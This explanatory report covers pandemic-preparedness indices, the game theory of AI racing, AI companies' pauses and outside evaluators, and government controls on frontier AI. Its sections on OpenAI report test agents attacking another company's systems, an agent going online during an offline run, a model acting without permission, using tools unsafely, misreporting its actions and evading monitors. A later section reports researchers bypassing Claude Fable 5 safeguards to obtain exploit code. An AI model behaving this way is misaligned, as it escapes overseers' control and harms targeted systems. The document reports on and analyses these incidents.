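Pandemic planners knew that an outbreak would come, but not when or which germ would cause it. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for factors such as laboratories, emergency plans, health care and political stability. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while New Zealand was 35th.

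COVID-19 appeared within months. Early studies found either no useful relationship between the scores and reported cases and deaths, or that countries rated better prepared did worse. The United States and Britain had some of the highest death tolls in the rich world, while New Zealand had hardly any deaths in the first two years.

Reported deaths are a poor measure, however, because a country that tests few people records few COVID deaths. Suppose the disease kills 200 people in every 100,000 in two countries. If one country records 90% of the deaths and the other 15%, their official rates will be 180 and 30, and the country that tests more will look six times worse. For 2020 and 2021, governments reported about 5.4 million COVID deaths, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. Prepared countries also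 tend to be rich and have older populations, which were most vulnerable to the virus.

When Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths and adjusted for age in 2023, countries with higher preparedness scores did better on average. Several of the researchers had worked on the index and so had an interest in defending it, but any careful analyst would want these corrections. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* was less favourable. It also adjusted its data, by estimating unreported infections in 177 countries, but found that preparedness scores explained neither infection rates nor the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

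The two studies measured different outcomes over different periods, so both could be right. Preparedness probably helped on average, but less than the index's designers hoped, and a country's score was a poor predictor of how that country would do. The index was still clearly wrong about the United States after the corrections. The country had excellent laboratories and hospitals, but the index could not be used to predict whether leaders would use them well or whether citizens would cooperate.

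The type of preparation seems to have mattered too. Britain's main plan was for influenza, and a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. After another coronavirus killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved a COVID test on 4 February 2020, when it had confirmed fewer than 20 cases. Years of research on related viruses and on mRNA allowed American scientists to design a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code.

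### Plans for more than one future

People who disagree about AI can still agree on a plan if it costs little. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and preparations costing $2 billion would prevent it. Anyone who thinks the chance of disaster is above 2% should support preparing. If the only effective measure is a permanent restriction that costs $40 billion, supporting it requires a chance above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities for AI. That is a reason to look first for measures that would be worthwhile at almost any plausible probability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly examines global threats under both the assumption that AI is a normal technology and the assumption that it may become hard to control.

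Measures that demand little will not be enough if the danger is large and close. Governments can partly address this by agreeing now on stricter measures that apply only when stated conditions are met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating an intelligence explosion as having begun once AI does 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. They also suggest limits on claiming space resources that would take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

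A trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. If the share of research done by AI doubled every six months and a government needed two years to act, it would have to start when the share was about 3% to be ready at 50%. Somebody outside the companies would also have to measure the share, since a developer facing new restrictions at 50% would have an incentive to report a lower figure. South Korea's arrangement worked partly because officials already had the legal power to act when the outbreak began.

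Reversible measures allow for mistakes in either direction, as the gene-splicing rules drawn up at Asilomar did. A rule on AI that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it would work similarly, though companies may build their business around even a temporary rule and then lobby to keep it. Some measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour are not reversible. They recommend cautiously promoting open models while staying ready to change course if AI does not develop as they expect, but a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

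General capacity to respond to emergencies is useful even if every forecast is wrong. Government engineers who can test an AI model, hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail, and laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar germ would all help in many different emergencies. But the American experience with COVID-19 suggests that such capacity should not be judged by what exists on paper. Even with a written plan, a hospital that has never practised a day without computers may not learn until a cyberattack whether its staff can find patients' drug records.

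## Can AI companies restrain themselves while they compete?

Unlike a hospital practising for a day without computers, an AI company that delays a model for safety has to worry about its rivals, because customers and researchers may leave for a company that did not delay. Whether restraint lasts depends on how much each company gains by racing while the others hold back, and on how much each can find out about the others.

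### When holding back pays

Suppose two equally capable companies must each decide whether to hold back a powerful model for more safety work or race ahead with it. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to one of the companies.

| What happens | If racing alone pays | If racing alone backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
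| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

If a company does best by racing while its rival holds back, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would get 3 by holding back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

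If racing alone backfires, perhaps because customers would desert the only company that cut corners, the payoff for racing alone falls to 2 and the others stay the same. The result is an assurance game. A company that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too (3 instead of 2), but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half. Good evidence about a rival's behaviour can therefore change the outcome, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does.

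Companies release one model after another, and repeated rounds can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in each later one, so it can expect to lose overall if another round is always more likely than not. But a company that expects the next model to decide who wins has little reason to care about later rounds, and the threat works only if each company notices when the other starts racing.

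### How rivals and information affect the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a mathematical model of a race in which safety precautions slow teams down. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the first powerful AI, which avoids disaster with probability s. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

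Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster, the second team can win only by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between them. The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. If the two teams are exactly level, this limit is zero and they abandon safety altogether. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% under complete enmity (e = 1) and 40% if enmity is 0.5.

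If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses safety of μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows all of them (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because somebody is likely to be close behind the leader. But if teams hardly mind losing and know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner will tend to be more capable. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Teams that find they are nearly level cut back drastically on safety, and on average this outweighs the extra care taken by a leader who finds she is far ahead.

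The model assumes one race with one winner, and it gives teams no way to check or punish one another's carelessness. It also leaves out that real companies can win customers by being safe. It therefore shows only that news about a rival's capabilities can be harmful. In an assurance game, companies need news that their rivals are keeping their safety promises, which the model doesn't address.

### Promises and their exits

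In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. In the model's terms, this was a promise to have very little enmity. But OpenAI decides for itself whether another project qualifies, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google. It doesn't appear to have given up anything to keep the promise, and rivals would be unwise to rely on it.

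OpenAI also had a board that could, on paper, overrule commercial interests. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. It is doubtful that the board was trying to slow AI down, but the episode shows that a board can do little with its legal power when a wealthier company is ready to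 hire the whole staff.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google later published their own frameworks, which suggests that companies copy one another's safety policies. They also copy the exceptions that let them relax those policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts this, because in that model a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But Anthropic's original promise was valuable mainly because it also applied in a close race.

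By June, Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep. That is a little harsh, since a conditional offer is sensible in an assurance game, but the condition is very demanding. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, there would be only a 33% chance that all five would agree.

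In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from February to June that year and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders could see when Mythos came out, but they have only Anthropic's word that it was ready in February.

### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled release

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its models for release. Agents in one of its tests had attacked another company's systems the month before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra still reached its first customers on 3 September, so the pause cost the company few sales.

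OpenAI soon had to stop again. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent got online during a training run that should have been offline. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and any work with outside tools for its most capable models. It had resumed this work by mid-November. Outsiders know these times and dates only because OpenAI published them.

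Both pauses followed OpenAI's own failures, so they are weak evidence of whether a company will slow down before anything goes wrong. Rivals also had an easy excuse not to follow, since the failures weren't theirs. In September, Amodei argued instead that every frontier developer should behave as if the July incident had been its own.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence of restraint. The model gave up less often than its predecessor when a task became difficult. But it kept going without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "there's a trade-off". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the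 plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model for later versions.

The delay let competitors pass OpenAI for a few weeks, though OpenAI remained competitive. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook the model on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, it scored 62 on the index, ahead of Carbon's 60 but behind Fable's 65.

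It is less clear how much the delay improved safety, since in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response to the new model's risk ratings. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute found more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The company clearly has a standard for releasing models, but outsiders cannot tell how strict it is.

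### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models were then so weak, he says, that studying their safety was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how training goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps.

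1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess models during training as well as afterwards.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

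Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. This was a sensible place to start, because companies have little reason to trust an agreement if they cannot see what the others are doing. The second step is harder, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should start setting standards voluntarily anyway, because laws take time.

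Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose companies include the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk proposed no policy.

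According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk did add that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker restraint than the one Amodei asked for, because keeping a model off the market protects the public from misuse but still lets its developer use it to build the next one. Companies withheld both Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra.

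### Who the evaluators are

By the end of November both companies had appointed evaluators, but on very different terms.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices from inside the company | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
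| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Tests models, including under attack | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One run; a broader second study not yet settled |
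| OpenAI | Transluce | Spends six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the strongest position at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

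Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The reporting may have helped, though the negotiations were already under way.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Independence is the hardest to guarantee, because the companies choose their own reviewers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its work.

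Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He would still rather have them than not. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Anthropic could address Krell's objection by letting in more evaluators as its models become more capable.

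OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, fall further short of what Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying evaluators can get unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that the evaluators can't see the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. No evaluator has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of the first step.

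Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why anyone was still negotiating when Altman had already promised it. The three have reason to resent OpenAI, but they had also worked closely with METR on its investigation of the July incident. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

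The promises about evaluators are still the clearest case of one AI company matching a rival's restraint. OpenAI made its promise on the day Anthropic announced its own, and within about two months it had signed up credible organisations. Agreeing on who could read which documents was much harder than publicly matching the promise.

### Anthropic speeds up

On 5 November METR published a separate study of Anthropic, which had begun before the company made its promise on embedded evaluators. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of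 the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

Anthropic therefore called for the industry to slow down while it was speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the gains came from unreleased models. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. In informal polls, staff using the most capable model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

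Amodei may still have been sincere. A chief executive who sees AI research accelerating inside his own company has a better reason than most to ask for a slowdown, and a large organisation cannot change course in six weeks. But the models driving the acceleration were not for sale, so withholding products would not have slowed it. Only limits on training, or on how a developer uses its own models, could have.

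Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Any company would give the first reason. The second has some support in the race model, where teams cut safety when they learn more about a rival's capabilities. However, the public had already learned the most alarming fact, that Anthropic had doubled its speed. Rivals could respond to that without knowing the details, but people who might want to restrain Anthropic could not tell how far to trust it.

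### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei announced further steps on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most basic stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Infocom reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to spend more time on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which makes it different from OpenAI's pauses. He also said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January.

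According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than that, since the company can still improve its existing models while it delays pretraining a new one.

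Anthropic's shares, which had started trading 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently weren't worried. But the rise doesn't show that they approved of the delay, because the shares joined a set of global stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will be able to see when pretraining begins. Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October, provides a partial check. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. But the prospectus also shows that the delay was already public by 30 November, and that Anthropic first disclosed it as a risk to profits.

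Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Frontier models had been finishing training every month or two, so two weeks is between a quarter and a half of the usual gap. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and safety research is exempt, so Anthropic gives up only two weeks of whatever advantage the new model has over the old one.

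The wait is a small restriction, but it is well targeted. It slows the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei named as one of his two main reasons for pacing, whereas most of the other measures concerned what customers could buy. Its weakness is the exemption for safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work and also make the model a better researcher, and Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt. METR's embedded team could in principle check the dates and the kind of work done, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay does not require anyone to do so.

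### What rivals did meanwhile

Hassabis backed Amodei's call in September. That same month Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

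Anthropic was releasing products too. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. On 30 November it said it would withhold new frontier models from general release until it was better at detecting misuse. If it withholds them for long, rivals could take its customers.

OpenAI responded on the day of Amodei's second essay with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. The statement included no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. thezvi reports that at about the same time OpenAI published the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of its basic models over the years, and suggested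 using it to track progress. A shared measure would help companies agree on a speed limit, but in the race model each company would also learn from it how far ahead or behind it was.

Amodei believes competition can promote safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Altman's quick promise fits this account. But nobody had matched Anthropic's six-week delay or its 14-day wait when Amodei announced them, and practices that help a company recruit spread more easily than ones that require it to give up a lead.

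thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is a poor one if the best company's safety is still far too weak. In that case Anthropic's example pushes everyone towards superintelligence faster and gives them an inadequate standard to copy. This objection depends on how safe the leading models are, which is what the evaluators are only beginning to find out.

### Objections to the slowdown

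Some critics think the companies are doing far too little. Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the nonprofit CivAI, says nothing in Amodei's second essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. His complaint was about the waiting periods of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose, so it applies even more strongly to Anthropic's own 14 days. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fear that outside approval could become "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with official approval. Amodei replies to people who want a full halt that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not describe what evidence would change the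 company's mind, so it would be difficult to hold Anthropic to the promise.

Critics also suspect that AI companies talk of danger because it helps them sell shares and win favourable rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging from years of reporting on technology companies that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Karpf still sees a commercial interest, noting that when Anthropic called for a slowdown it was leading the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Tech Trenches finds that the company's warnings in 2026 repeatedly appeared around the time of a product launch or fundraising event, but admits it cannot prove that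 anyone planned this. Frontier developers launch products and raise money so often that many warnings would fall near one of these events by chance.

A chief executive's sincerity may matter less than either side thinks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a sincere chief executive who holds back alone still loses ground to her rivals. If a company has to let evaluators in, it is easier to check even when its chief executive is cynical. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

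Other critics see the beginnings of a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says rules that only rich developers can afford would let those developers write the regulations and keep competitors out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily bear the cost of tests, evaluators and waiting periods. This worry is reasonable for future rules but fits the companies' behaviour in 2026 less well, because a cartel restricts supply to keep prices up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, and Google had already undercut that model with Carbon. The companies had slightly limited their competition over the timing of training, but they were competing hard on everything else.

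Trump objects that a slowdown would help China. Amodei answers that American developers' lead over Chinese ones is large enough to allow some caution, though he puts it at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a twelve-month lead and a quarter of a six-month one, so American developers may be able to delay once, but not every few months. Amodei would protect the lead by cutting off exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and by making it harder to steal or copy American models. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation, but the export controls he relies on to make a slowdown safe give Beijing a reason to refuse.

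## What can governments still decide?

Governments can keep chips out of China and force AI companies to delay training runs, while Amodei can postpone only his own company's. Some government powers have already changed what developers do, but others exist only in draft bills.

### Chips and computing power

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over any of these companies can limit who trains large models.

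The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions that stayed just inside the limits. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. DeepSeek then trained a competitive model on about 2,000 of the weaker chips by using them very efficiently. The controls changed developers' decisions, but one change was that a Chinese company learned to manage with fewer chips.

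By November 2026 the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule, announced on 16 November, that requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

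Besides stopping exports to China, Amodei wants Congress to cut off this kind of remote access. According to Infocom, he asked Congress to attach three existing chip-control bills to its annual defence act. Trump has suggested instead that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would preserve an American lead in quality, but a buyer with enough electricity can often make up for slower chips by using more of them.

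Lawmakers also use computing power to decide which developers to regulate. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's main law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, just enough for California's law to apply. Officials can check such a figure fairly easily, but it measures danger badly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Lawmakers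 would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies.

### Testing and the power to block a model

The American government showed in June 2026 that it already had the power to restrict who could use an AI model on sale. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by asking it to look for software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

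Anthropic said its own tests showed that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that after two weeks the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted its controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department can bring the restrictions back if Anthropic fails to do so.

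This is the clearest case of a government changing a frontier developer's decision, and it took effect at once, but it is a poor template for regulation. A government can issue an export order without a model having failed any agreed test, so other developers could learn little about what would get their own models blocked. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the shutdown was costly and that critics thought it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. That month OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, but said such oversight should not become the long-term default. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over models used in Europe as a "kill switch".

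The formal American system is much weaker. An executive order that Trump signed in June lets developers voluntarily offer a new model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. In an essay that month, Amodei proposed mandatory testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Under his proposal, the government could block or withdraw an AI model because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He wanted a short list and safeguards against favouritism so that officials could not use these powers to punish companies they disliked.

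A testing law also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre must evaluate each frontier model but cannot block it. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. If developers submitted twenty models in a year and the centre could evaluate only ten, the other ten could be released untested. The institute also says that a government-run system might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

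The European Commission has had stronger formal powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model if that fails. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission may have to act after people have begun to rely on it.

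### Liability

Courts can make developers pay for harm without deciding in advance which models are safe. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the loss it would guard against multiplied by the probability of that loss.

The threat of being sued seems to have changed at least one AI product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A year later the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It was also facing other lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so the change can't be attributed to Garcia's case alone.

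Liability works less well for the largest risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but no insurer could cover such a loss either. Victims must also prove that a particular model caused their injury, which is difficult if a criminal used several models or a developer kept poor records.

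EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker may have to pay for defects even without negligence. In the United States, Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed every safety rule. Otherwise a developer that passed the required tests would have less reason to fix a danger the tests missed. A plaintiff may also ask a judge to stop an activity. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), in the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, mentions a lawsuit that seeks to halt AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. An order that broad would be extraordinary, since judges usually want evidence of specific and imminent harm.

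### Audits and disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass these two transparency laws and a third, SB 315 in Illinois.

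The larger developers were already publishing safety policies, so California's law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. The main change is that a company that ignores its own policy may now be breaking the law. But the company can change the policy as long as it explains why, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. Amodei now considers transparency laws inadequate.

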